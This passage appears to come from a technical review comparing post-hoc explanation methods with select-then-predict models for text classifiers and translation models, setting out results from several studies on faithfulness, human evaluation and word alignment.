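Treviso and Martins ran a simulation test on four collections of reviews and news articles and on the sentence pairs of SNLI. Here the second classifier, which guesses the first one's answer, is a simple linear one that gets the highlighted words without their order. For SNLI, the words come from the first sentence, and the linear classifier also gets the whole second sentence. The post-hoc methods explain a recurrent network with softmax attention and send a fixed number of words, which is ten for the long film reviews of IMDB. The built-in methods have classifiers of their own and set the number themselves. The table shows how often the guess was right, in per cent:

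| Highlight | Film-review sentences | IMDB | News topics | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradient × input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Softmax attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Selective sparsemax | 85.2 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 82.4 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 84.9 | 76.8 |
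| HardKuma | 85.2 | 94.7 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 75.0 |

HardKuma scores highest on IMDB, at 94.7%, against 93.1% for softmax attention. But Treviso and Martins treat scores as comparable only when the methods explain the same classifier, and HardKuma explains its own. HardKuma also sends 24 words on average, more than twice as many as the attention method.

On Yelp, Lei and colleagues' model sends nine words on average and reaches 84.9%, while attention sends ten and reaches 81.0%. But Lei and colleagues' model classifies only 70.1% of reviews correctly, compared with 75.8% for the network with softmax attention and 68.8% for a linear classifier that reads the full text. A model that does little better than a linear classifier is probably also easier for a linear classifier to imitate, so its higher score needn't mean that its highlights are better.

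The sparsemax classifier allows a cleaner comparison because both kinds of method can explain it. Its ten most-attended words form a post-hoc highlight, and all the words with a weight above zero form a built-in one. On IMDB, the linear classifier was right 93.3% of the time with the post-hoc highlight and 93.2% with the built-in one. On Yelp, the built-in highlight was a point better, with 24 words instead of ten, and on SNLI it was almost a point worse. With the classifier held fixed, building in the selection made almost no difference. These results don't test select-then-predict models, because both highlights come from the same attention weights over vectors that mix information from the whole text.

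Among the post-hoc methods, gradient times input did worst on every dataset. The erasure method depends on attention because it repeatedly finds the most-attended word, zeroes it and runs the classifier again. On IMDB, the words it selected overlapped by 85% with those selected by softmax attention, so its 92.2% result mostly reflects attention and is little evidence about scoring words by deletion.

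Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer together with the linear classifier, rewarding the pair when the classifier correctly guessed the original prediction. When the explainer was always given that prediction, the guesses were right for 99.9% of IMDB validation texts, but the words it sent had an entropy of only 3.7, compared with 9.4 for softmax attention. If the unit is bits, that is as varied as about 13 equally frequent words, instead of about 670. The explainer had apparently learned to send stock words for each prediction, so its near-perfect score is not evidence of faithfulness. For their other experiments, Treviso and Martins used a version that is given the prediction only 20% of the time.

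### When people do the guessing

They then replaced the linear classifier with people. Two annotators per dataset saw the words of 200 texts as a shuffled cloud and guessed the label. The post-hoc methods now sent five words for IMDB and four for SNLI. The table again shows how often the guess matched the classifier, in per cent, with the linear classifier's result on the same texts:

| Highlight | IMDB: linear classifier | IMDB: people | SNLI: linear classifier | SNLI: people |
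|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 84.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 65.8 |
| Erasure | 94.0 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Softmax attention | 93.0 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Selective sparsemax | 92.5 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 72.3 |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 93.5 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| HardKuma | 93.5 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 79.3 |
| Trained explainer | 98.5 | 96.8 | 93.5 | 58.0 |

On IMDB, the linear classifier did equally well with attention and with the two select-then-predict models, but people did clearly worse with the latter. A likely reason is that the select-then-predict models sent 24 and 39 words on average, and a long cloud often mixes praise with criticism. For a favourable review of a documentary about factory workers, HardKuma sent "excellent" and "great" along with "dumb" and "horrible". A linear classifier can add up the weights it has for each word, while a person has to guess which words the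 reviewer applied to the film.

On SNLI the order is reversed, and HardKuma is the best automatic method for people and the worst for the linear classifier. This seems to come from the network, because HardKuma uses a different design for SNLI that is 85.5% accurate, while the attention classifiers are 78 to 79% accurate. People found the true label about equally often with HardKuma's words (87.5%) and with those of selective entmax attention (87.0%), but they matched HardKuma's prediction more often (79.3% against 75.3%). People who are usually right will agree more often with a more accurate classifier, whichever words they are shown.

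On IMDB, people identified the classifier's predictions best from the words chosen by the trained explainer, which selected fewer than three per review. On SNLI, its partner model identified 93.5% of the predictions, but people identified only 58.0% and marked 65% of their answers as unsure. Like L2X and INVASE, the explainer had apparently learned to signal the prediction to its partner model in a code that is hard for anyone else to interpret.

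### A planted clue

Zhou and colleagues' planted-evidence test is the only one here with a known correct answer, which is the articles in each beer review.

Zhou and colleagues trained versions of two select-then-predict models, HardKuma and Lei and colleagues' model. Nearly all of them picked out the articles with close to the best possible precision and recall. The exception was HardKuma at the lowest selection rate, which tended to keep the first few words of a review, though these still included some articles.

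Attention did much worse. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, which is hardly better than spreading the attention evenly. In the harder version with decoys, when the evidence was in the first half of the review, the real clues got 15.9% of the attention and the decoys 5.9%, but the clues' share had a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. When the evidence was in the second half, the clues got 12.0% and the decoys slightly more. The select-then-predict models kept almost nothing but articles in this version too, though they sometimes kept decoys and missed real clues. Lei and colleagues' model was more prone to this than HardKuma.

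This is the clearest lead for built-in selection in any of these experiments, though the selectors had the advantage of a target length close to the true share of articles. The rest of the lead is probably because the selectors choose among the words themselves, while attention chooses among an LSTM's output vectors. A method that traces the prediction back to the input words, such as integrated gradients or deletion, might also have found the articles, but Zhou and colleagues tested no such method on text.

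They did test five post-hoc methods on bird photographs, including gradients, LIME and SHAP, and none gave the planted watermarks consistently high scores. The methods recognised a watermark better when it was present than when the model relied on its absence. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, though someone looking for hidden flaws in a dataset needs more help with the faint ones. These results are a reason for caution about post-hoc methods in general, but pixels differ too much from words to compare the results with those of the selectors on beer reviews.

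### Reviews from an unfamiliar domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras examined how well both families work on texts from a different source than the training data. They used six review datasets and tested each model on the kind of review it was trained on and on two others. For example, they trained a model on Yelp reviews and tested it on film reviews. They explained a BERT classifier with five post-hoc methods: attention, scaled attention, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input.

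Scaled attention had the best normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all 18 combinations of training and test data. The other methods often scored little or no better than random highlights. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, the same as gradient times input and higher than attention (0.22) and DeepLift (0.25). Random highlights also matched attention on familiar text, with both having a sufficiency of 0.34 when the model was trained and tested on digital music reviews.

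For the select-then-predict models, Chrysostomou and Aletras measured accuracy instead. HardKuma was statistically level with a classifier that reads the full text in 9 of the 12 new-domain pairs, and FRESH in only 5. That looks like a win for HardKuma, but its yardstick is much lower. HardKuma uses LSTMs, so its counterpart is an LSTM, while FRESH and its counterpart use BERT. Averaging the published F1 scores, with FRESH using scaled attention, makes this clear:

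| Model | Same domain (6 datasets) | New domain (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 81.7 | 75.3 |
| FRESH | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| LSTM, full text | 78.0 | 63.0 |
| HardKuma | 75.4 | 60.8 |

In new domains, FRESH is 9.1 points better than HardKuma, but the BERT classifier is 12.3 points better than the LSTM, so the network more than explains FRESH's advantage. Relative to its own counterpart, FRESH loses more than HardKuma, 5.4 points against 2.2. Much of that comes from one pair. When trained on Yelp and tested on film-review sentences, FRESH scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text classifier. (Chrysostomou and Aletras write that FRESH with the better scores beats HardKuma in all cases, but this pair is an exception.)

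"Statistically level" is also a weak claim with five runs per model. HardKuma trained on IMDB scored 47.2 on Yelp, and the full-text LSTM scored 41.0. Both scores are worse than expected from random guessing between two classes, so it means little that using only the highlighted words didn't lower the score there. But HardKuma never lost more than 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, which is encouraging for a model that kept between a tenth and a third of the words.

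FRESH takes its words from a post-hoc method, but a more faithful method doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Chrysostomou and Aletras, who had expected it to, ranked the five post-hoc methods by faithfulness and by the accuracy FRESH reached with them. Only 4 of the 36 rank correlations were statistically significant. With five methods, however, only a correlation of about 0.9 could be significant, and 16 of the 18 correlations for sufficiency were positive, so the results don't rule out a link. On grocery reviews, DeepLift's highlights had lower sufficiency and comprehensiveness than random ones, yet FRESH scored 67.2 with them, almost as much as with scaled attention (67.3) and more than with plain attention (62.6).

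This makes sense, because FRESH's second classifier can learn to use words that the first one handles badly when they stand alone.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared how two models rank the words of the same text, one trained on that text's domain and one on another. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave very similar rankings for both models, and FRESH was least accurate with these two methods. They conclude that a lower correlation between the rankings goes with less reliance on accidental patterns in the training data. A simpler explanation may be that the two methods' scores depend more on the text and its embeddings than on the model, which would make the rankings similar whatever the model had learned.

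### Both families on the same network

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, removed the difference in architecture by building every model on BigBird, a Transformer for long texts. They compared post-hoc methods with two select-then-predict models. One was FRESH, using integrated gradients. The other was A2R, which adds a second predictor that reads the full text during training, to guide the one that sees only the highlight. UNIREX itself is a framework for training a classifier and a highlighter with four goals at once:

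loss = task error + α₁ · comprehensiveness loss + α₂ · sufficiency loss + α₃ · disagreement with human highlights

The next table shows comprehensiveness, followed by accuracy or F1 on the task. The UNIREX results are for the version with separate networks for classifying and highlighting.

| Task | Integrated gradients, ordinary classifier | FRESH | A2R | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.119 / 93.8 | 0.219 / 78.8 | 0.283 / 79.4 | 0.319 / 93.8 |
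| Long film reviews | 0.134 / 95.3 | 0.234 / 94.0 | 0.267 / 79.8 | 0.283 / 94.3 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.216 / 63.6 | 0.037 / 24.8 | 0.014 / 21.8 | 0.293 / 62.5 |
| Questions about passages | 0.162 / 69.8 | 0.176 / 64.5 | −0.010 / 36.4 | 0.135 / 67.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.308 / 90.8 | 0.120 / 72.9 | 0.053 / 52.7 | 0.335 / 90.5 |

The select-then-predict models have better comprehensiveness than integrated gradients on film reviews, but worse on common-sense questions and sentence pairs. Their comprehensiveness is low on the common-sense questions because their accuracies there, 24.8% and 21.8%, are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. A model that is guessing has little confidence to begin with, so removing the highlighted words can't lower it much.

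Sufficiency is even less informative here, because the select-then-predict models get a perfect 0 by construction. Chan and colleagues rescale each measure so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This combined faithfulness score can be misleading. On questions about passages, A2R's F1 was 36.4 in all three training runs, which suggests that it gave every text the same label, yet its combined score was 0.404, higher than that of integrated gradients (0.280) or UNIREX (0.327). A model that always gives the same label will give it from any highlight, so its sufficiency can be good even when the highlights are uninformative.

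The best version of UNIREX beat the strongest competitor by an average of 32.9% on a composite of faithfulness, agreement with human highlights and task performance. The classifier still sees all the text, so it keeps almost all of its accuracy. But Chan and colleagues train UNIREX on human highlights and on the two measures they then use to evaluate it. In the version with two networks, the faithfulness losses change only the classifier, which learns to depend on the words that the highlighter marks. The highlighter learns to imitate human highlights.

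In a control experiment on film-review sentences, UNIREX trained a classifier to depend on the words that people had *not* marked. Comprehensiveness for those words rose to 0.242, twice the value for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier, though sufficiency got worse. So UNIREX may produce a classifier that relies on its highlights, which is a respectable goal, but it doesn't show what an existing classifier relies on.

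Chan and colleagues also had five annotators read 50 sentences with highlights and guess the sentiment the model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX and 41.2% with a version of A2R trained on human highlights. Chan and colleagues attribute the low figure to A2R giving sensible-looking highlights for wrong predictions. This can't fully explain it, because this version of A2R classified 81.3% of the test sentences correctly, so people who simply guessed the true label should have matched its predictions far more often. The figure is weak evidence, since the study used only 50 sentences and agreement between annotators was fairly low.

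Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, adapt the highlight to the classifier instead. A single model reads the full text and returns both a prediction and a mask for each class. As in their mask optimisation, training adjusts the mask until the marked text alone gives the right label and the rest doesn't. The classifying part learns only from complete texts, so it can't learn to use the mask as a code for the label, and it shouldn't lose accuracy.

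They tested the method on film reviews and on scientific abstracts about invasive species, where one abstract can belong to several classes and needs a separate highlight for each. They report the best agreement with human highlights so far on both tasks, along with high faithfulness. Like predict-select-verify, the method does not guarantee that unmarked words had no effect. It is trained like a built-in method but has only the guarantees of a post-hoc one, which makes the two families harder to compare.

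### Tests that include LIME

Neither Treviso and Martins nor Chrysostomou and Aletras tested LIME, although it is among the best-known post-hoc methods. Most tests of LIME compare it only with other post-hoc methods. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used LIME and two versions of SHAP to explain 100 predictions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model. All three had better sufficiency and comprehensiveness than deleting one word at a time or choosing words at random. One would expect this if the texts contain redundant evidence, as the toy review does.

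Other experiments only partly support this. LIME beat deletion on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, and it mostly lost to random search in Hase and colleagues' experiments. LIME is therefore a reasonable post-hoc method but not an especially strong one, so a select-then-predict model that beats it may still lose to better post-hoc methods.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* also shows that one method's lead over another can depend on the measure. One of its SHAP versions fits the log-odds of the prediction, which is the score before the logistic function converts it to a probability. This version was significantly better than ordinary Kernel SHAP as measured by the drop in log-odds, but the difference disappeared when the same highlights for the same model were measured by the drop in probability.

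Chrysostomou and Aletras found that results vary a lot from one dataset to another, and they report that *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) found the same. A single ranking of post-hoc methods, or a single number for the whole family, would hide this variation.

### Faithfulness scores and a legal expert

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared post-hoc highlights on a harder task. A classifier based on LEGAL-BERT predicted from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, with an F1 score of 0.77. The cases are long, averaging about 4,300 tokens.

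Two methods were the main subject. MaRC is the mask optimisation of Brinner and Zarrieß. ISR tries seven ways of scoring words, including random scores, with different highlight lengths, and for each text keeps the highlight whose removal changes the prediction most. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are normalized here, so higher is better for both:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the highlight alone (higher is better) | F1 without the highlight (lower is better) |
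|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The methods rank differently on almost every measure. Attention has about the same sufficiency as random words, but the classifier reaches an F1 of 0.73 using only attention's highlights, nearly as high as with the full text. Apparently the classifier often still chose the right label, but with less confidence. ISR scores below LIME on sufficiency and well above it on comprehensiveness, so the reversal that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible also occurs with a trained network. ISR probably does well on comprehensiveness and not on sufficiency because it selects its highlights by a criterion very close to comprehensiveness.

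MaRC may lead for similar reasons. It optimises both measures directly, and Namazov and colleagues didn't hold highlight length constant. To remove the effect of length, they also ran the retraining test ROAR. On that test, attention did best, and ISR was ahead of MaRC.

Two legal experts also helped evaluate the highlights. One marked the passages in ten cases that supported a violation. The other saw only the highlighted text and judged whether it supported the outcome and whether it was enough to conclude that there had been a violation. ISR's highlights failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many of the highlights were broken snippets such as "the city . 6 . on an", or stopped just before the legally important words. The first expert had marked fewer and longer passages, usually whole paragraphs. These totalled 3,959 tokens, against 5,183 for MaRC's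 highlights, and the second expert found them far more sufficient.

The highlights may still be faithful, because the classifier may predict violations from dates and procedural phrases that no lawyer would cite. But mask optimisation can also find fragments that happen to trigger a confident answer, like the one-word questions of Feng and colleagues. A nonsensical snippet with a high sufficiency score fits both explanations, and telling them apart would take a classifier with a known flaw, as in the planted-evidence test. The study also used only ten cases and one judge, and it included no select-then-predict model.

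*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) supports the same caution about sufficiency. It describes the measure as useful for ranking methods, though the meaning of a high or low value remains vague. Its experiments also did not confirm that adding highlights with good sufficiency scores to a classifier's input helps the classifier.

### Family, network or measure

On film-review sentences, Chrysostomou and Aletras's FRESH model lost 13.3 points of accuracy when it selected words with integrated gradients and only 2.4 points when it used scaled attention. Chan and colleagues used integrated gradients in UNIREX, where FRESH lost 15 points on the same dataset with the same network as the full-text classifier. Most of that loss probably comes from their use of integrated gradients, which weakens it as an argument against select-then-predict models.

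The poor results for gradients need a similar correction. Treviso and Martins, like Chrysostomou and Aletras, multiplied the gradient by the input embedding. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient had better sufficiency than this product on all five tasks and better comprehensiveness on four. It also did better than integrated gradients on both measures on all five tasks. Multiplying by the embedding may add noise, since an embedding's size need not reflect the word's importance to a particular prediction. These results don't show that the plain gradient is a good method, but tests of the product aren't enough to conclude that gradients in general do badly on text.

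Some of the accuracy loss seems to come from the family itself. When both classifiers use BERT and scaled attention chooses the words, FRESH still loses 2.9 points on familiar kinds of reviews and 5.4 on new ones. The two classifiers differ mainly in how much of the text they receive.

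## Which methods do better on translation models

On translation models, methods that remove words or their contributions and measure the effect do well in every study that includes one. Gradient times input comes last or nearly last in all of them, and which of attention and the gradient norm does better depends on the test. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing post-hoc methods with each other, because the select-then-predict design is hard to adapt to models that write text word by word.

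### Why a selector leaks in a translation model

Each word of a translation needs its own set of highlighted words, drawn from both the source sentence and the translation so far. The last word of a 25-word translation of a 25-word sentence has 49 candidate words to highlight.

Vafa and colleagues explain why this is a problem for a selector. A Transformer computes a vector for each word of the translation and reuses it for all later predictions, which keeps the amount of computation in training manageable. Suppose the translation so far is "The old man closed his" and the next word is "eyes". A selector might keep only "closed" and "his". But the model had already used the vector for "closed" to predict "his", and choosing "his" over "her" required information from "man". The vector for "closed" therefore carries that information into the prediction of "eyes", even though the highlight leaves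 out "man".

Computing fresh vectors for every output word would stop the leak. For a text of T words, attention takes on the order of T² steps, so repeating it for each of the T predictions takes on the order of T³. With 30 words, that is 27,000 steps instead of 900. Vafa and colleagues call this infeasible. It may be feasible for short sentences and small models, given enough compute, but none of the comparisons below includes a model that does this.

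Other methods build the selection into attention. Hard attention picks source positions outright, which raises the same training problem as a selector's mask. Sparse attention is easier to train and doesn't lower translation quality. Treviso and Martins trained three English-German models that differed only in their attention function and measured BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The softmax model scored 20.5, the sparsemax model 20.8 and the entmax model 21.1. But as in text classifiers, a zero weight doesn't keep a word's information out of the other vectors.

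### Greedy rationalization

Vafa and colleagues also prove that the usual training objective for selectors never needs a random selection. For any predictor, some fixed set of words for each prediction does at least as well. One can therefore skip the selector and search for that set directly. They define the best highlight for an output word as the smallest set of source and target words from which the model would still predict that word. Finding it exactly is intractable, so their method, greedy rationalization, builds the set up one word at a time:

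1. Start with the last word produced, which a Transformer needs in order to predict the next one.
2. Try adding each remaining word, from the source or from the translation so far, and run the model on each of the resulting sets.
3. Keep the word that raises the probability of the model's actual output the most.
4. Stop when that output is the model's most probable word, and otherwise return to step 2.

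In the paper's example, a language model has produced "bark", and "dogs" is the only word highlighted so far. Adding "loud" raises the probability of "bark" to 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry", 0.04 for "The" and 0.03 for "and", so the method highlights "loud" next.

The greedy search needs many runs of the model, but each run processes only a few words. With GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, an explanation took 0.30 seconds on average. It took 1.22 seconds when the model received the full text with the other words masked, and an exhaustive search took over a minute. On 40 examples short enough for an exhaustive search, the greedy highlights were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones, compared with 2.6 times for averaged attention, the best of the other methods.

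The highlight is sufficient by definition, but only in the weak sense that the predicted word is the model's first choice. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.9 with the full context and 0.2 with the highlight, the search still stops there as long as every other word is below 0.2. Because the search stops at the first sufficient set, it would keep only one of the two adjectives in the toy review.

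### Training the model on incomplete contexts

The search depends on the model's predictions from a handful of words, which an ordinary translation model has never had to make. Ideally, the model would average its predictions over all the possible missing words. Suppose the first word is "hungry" and the missing second word is "dogs" with probability 0.6 or "cats" with probability 0.4. If "bark" follows "hungry dogs" half the time and never follows "hungry cats", the right probability for "bark" is 0.3. With a vocabulary of 10,000 and three missing words, there are a trillion combinations, too many to average over directly.

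Ordinary models don't predict well when part of their input is missing. If GPT-2 receives only the word "the", at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues also trained small models on strings of 17 random binary digits followed by the digit that occurred more often. A model trained only on full strings made overconfident predictions from a few digits, although it did as well on full strings as a model trained with digits missing.

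Their remedy is to train the model further on texts with words dropped at random. This should make its predictions from partial contexts agree with those from full ones, a property they call compatibility. If each word of a 1,024-token text has an even chance of being kept, 99% of the samples keep between 464 and 560 tokens, so the model is never trained on contexts as short as a highlight. For translation, they therefore kept the full context half the time and otherwise dropped enough words to leave an average of about one per sentence. The model's BLEU score was 34.8 both before and after this extra training.

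The extra training is easy to accept because it leaves translation quality unchanged. But the retrained model may reach its translations differently from the original, so the highlights explain only the retrained model.

### Stray words from an unrelated sentence

To test faithfulness, Vafa and colleagues translated 1,000 sentences with a German-English Transformer and joined them into random pairs. Each example has two unrelated source sentences followed by their two translations. Since the model translated each sentence alone, the words highlighted for a word in one translation shouldn't include any from the other sentence or its translation. For each method, they added words in its order of importance until the model predicted the right word.

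| Method | Stray source words per highlight | Stray target words per highlight | Highlights with a stray source word | Highlights with a stray target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient norm | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
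| Gradient × input | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |

Greedy rationalization has the fewest stray words, but gradient norm includes words from the wrong source sentence less often, in 6% of highlights compared with 9% for greedy rationalization. When a greedy highlight includes such words, it has 1.3 of them on average, while a gradient-norm highlight has nearly seven. This difference comes largely from the stopping rule. If a ranking puts one necessary word near the bottom, the highlight has to include everything above it. Greedy search avoids this because it chooses each word for what it adds to the words already selected. It also directly optimizes the criterion that determines when a highlight is finished, an advantage that search methods had on text classifiers too.

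The right answer in this test is nearly known, though less certain than with planted evidence. The model translated the sentences separately, but the methods explain its behaviour on the joined text, where it may use a word from the wrong sentence. A highlight that includes that word would be faithful but still count as an error. This is unlikely to explain one method's more than six stray words per highlight, since the other methods explain the same model and highlight far fewer.

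### Word alignment is a test of plausibility

Translation has an older source of human highlights. For word alignments, bilingual annotators mark which source words correspond to which words of the translation, and they often separate sure links from merely possible ones. Alignment error rate compares these with the links that a method proposes:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where A is the set of proposed links, S the set of sure links, and P the set of possible links, which includes the sure ones. A method can propose a possible link without penalty but loses nothing by leaving it out. Lower is better. If the annotators mark only sure links, as in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), the error rate is 1 minus the F1 score.

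For "zone économique européenne", a method that links each French word only to its English counterpart has an error rate of 0. If it also links each French word to a second English word, three of its six links are right, and the error rate is 1 − 6/9, or 0.33.

The measure is very sensitive to length. If an output word has one sure link, a ten-word highlight that contains the right word has an error rate of 0.82, and a five-word highlight that contains it has 0.67. This matters for the results of Vafa and colleagues on 500 hand-aligned German-English sentences:

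| Method | Source words per highlight | Alignment error rate | First word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.9 | 0.78 | 64% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 0.82 | 63% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.84 | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Gradient × input | 13.2 | 0.90 | 40% |

Greedy rationalization has the lowest error rate, probably because its highlights are less than half as long as those of the other methods. On the first source word each method picks, averaged attention does slightly better than greedy rationalization and gradient norm. Integrated gradients and gradient times input do much worse on both measures.

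Alignments record which words a bilingual person sees as corresponding, and the model may have used something else. Annotators will link "Angeles" to its source word, for example, even if the model wrote it only because "Los" came before. Alignments also don't cover the earlier words of the translation, which may be most of the evidence. Some output words have no counterpart in the source. In their 2020 study of translation models, Li and colleagues give the example of "as a result of" in a sentence about flight delays, where the Chinese source simply puts two clauses side by side. Between 4.7% and 9.2% of the output words in their three test sets have no link, and alignment error rate skips them.

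These are the words for which an explanation would be most interesting, since it isn't obvious where they came from.

### Guessing the next word from a few others

Li and colleagues propose a faithfulness test that covers every output word. For each one, a method picks the most important source word and the most important word of the translation so far. A new network then learns to predict the translation model's choice from these two words alone. The score is the new network's perplexity on held-out sentences. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely words, out of a vocabulary of almost 9,000. They tried three kinds of network and used the lowest perplexity, because a poor score might otherwise be due to the network rather than the words the method picked.

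The table gives German-English results for a Transformer. Deletion here means setting a word's embedding to zeros.

| Method | New network | Original model, other words masked | New network, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5.5 | 54.3 | 5.4 |
| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 193.4 | 15.1 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 196.9 | 17.0 |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 13,400 | 197.4 |

With the new networks, the methods came out in the same order on all six datasets, which cover translation from German, Chinese and French into English. The order also held with up to several words per side and when the model was given its own output instead of a human translation. For a recurrent translation model, whose attention covers only the source, perplexity was 6.5 for deletion, 7.8 for gradient norm and 154.9 for gradient times input.

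The third column shows why they trained networks instead of masking the other words and running the original model. The masked model's perplexities are enormous because it was never trained on two-word contexts, and its ranking of methods is less stable. When they drew new test sets at random from the Chinese-English data, the masked model reproduced its usual ranking 75% of the time, while the trained networks reproduced theirs every time. On the larger German and Chinese datasets, masking even put attention ahead of gradient norm, though deletion still came first.

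Training a new network avoids the problem with unfamiliar inputs but has the usual weakness of retraining tests, since the new network can predict the output from words the translation model did not use. Li and colleagues' explanation for why deletion scores best is consistent with this concern. Deletion yielded 1.62 million distinct combinations of two selected words and an output, compared with 1.97 million for attention and 2.62 million for gradient times input. Its combinations recur more often, so a new network can learn them more easily. They may recur because the translation model relies on such regularities, but a method that favoured common word pairs would get the same benefit even if the model did not rely on them.

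As in FRESH, a second model predicts from words that a post-hoc method chose, and with so few words, separate vectors are practical. But the set-up couldn't work as a translator, because the deletion and gradient scores are computed for an output word that the full model has already chosen.

Treviso and Martins ran a similar test on their English-German models, which are recurrent networks with attention. A second model receives the translation so far and a few source words without their order, and guesses the next word. The table shows how often it guessed what the translation model had chosen, in per cent:

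| Source words chosen by | None | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 22.0 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| Softmax attention | 22.0 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Entmax attention | 22.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Sparsemax attention | 22.1 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

One source word chosen by attention raises the success rate by about 40 points, while five words chosen by gradient times input raise it by only 18. Sparse attention does no better than softmax. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a built-in method, but it is only a rough test. The evaluation keeps only the few words with the highest weights in every row of the table, so the exact zeros that sparse attention produces hardly matter. Each kind of attention also explains a different translation model.

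In both tests, the highlight can reveal more about the prediction than it would for a classifier, because choosing which source word to translate next is part of the translation model's task. In the example above, someone who learns that the next French word depends on "Area" can guess "zone" without knowing why the model started with the last word of the English phrase. A method that highlighted only the source word being translated would do very well, whatever else the model had used to make its choice.

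### Attribution maps as help for a student model

This problem is much larger in the most extensive comparison. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used eight methods to compute attributions for two trained translation models, the teachers: Marian-MT and the larger mBART. Each attribution is a map that scores every pair of source word and target word. They then trained a small student model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining the maps with the attention scores in its encoder. The idea is that the better a map captures how the teacher translates, the more it should help the student.

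The table shows the student's BLEU scores for German-English when the attention scores are multiplied by the map, which is the best way of combining the two. In the first and last columns, the student learns to produce human translations. In the middle column, it learns to reproduce the teacher's own translations, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

| Map given to the student | Marian-MT maps, human translations | Marian-MT maps, teacher's translations | mBART maps, human translations |
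|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepLift | 34.2 | 66.3 | 28.4 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |

Attention and value zeroing score clearly higher than the other methods, and the ranking is similar for French and Arabic. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over randomly chosen baselines, scores lowest. With mBART, attention puts high weight on the last source token for every output word. Adding this attention map to the student's attention lowered the score to 25.0, slightly worse than using no map, while value zeroing still raised it to 43.4.

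The gains are too large to reflect the quality of the explanations alone. With maps from mBART, the French-English score rose from 27.1 to 63.0. The student receives the map at test time as well as in training, and the map was computed using the target translation. It has a column for every word of that translation, so it reveals the translation's length and which source words correspond to each position. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. Using the teacher's own translations doesn't remove the leak, because the maps are then computed from those translations.

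Two further results suggest that the student uses the maps more as information about the answer than as an account of how to translate. The maps help in the encoder, where attention relates source words to each other, even though the maps' scores relate source words to target words. They mostly did harm in the cross-attention, which does relate source words to target words, and replacing it with Arabic-English maps typically lowered BLEU by about 26 points. The suggested reason is that a student that starts its translation differently can no longer use a map made for one fixed sequence of words.

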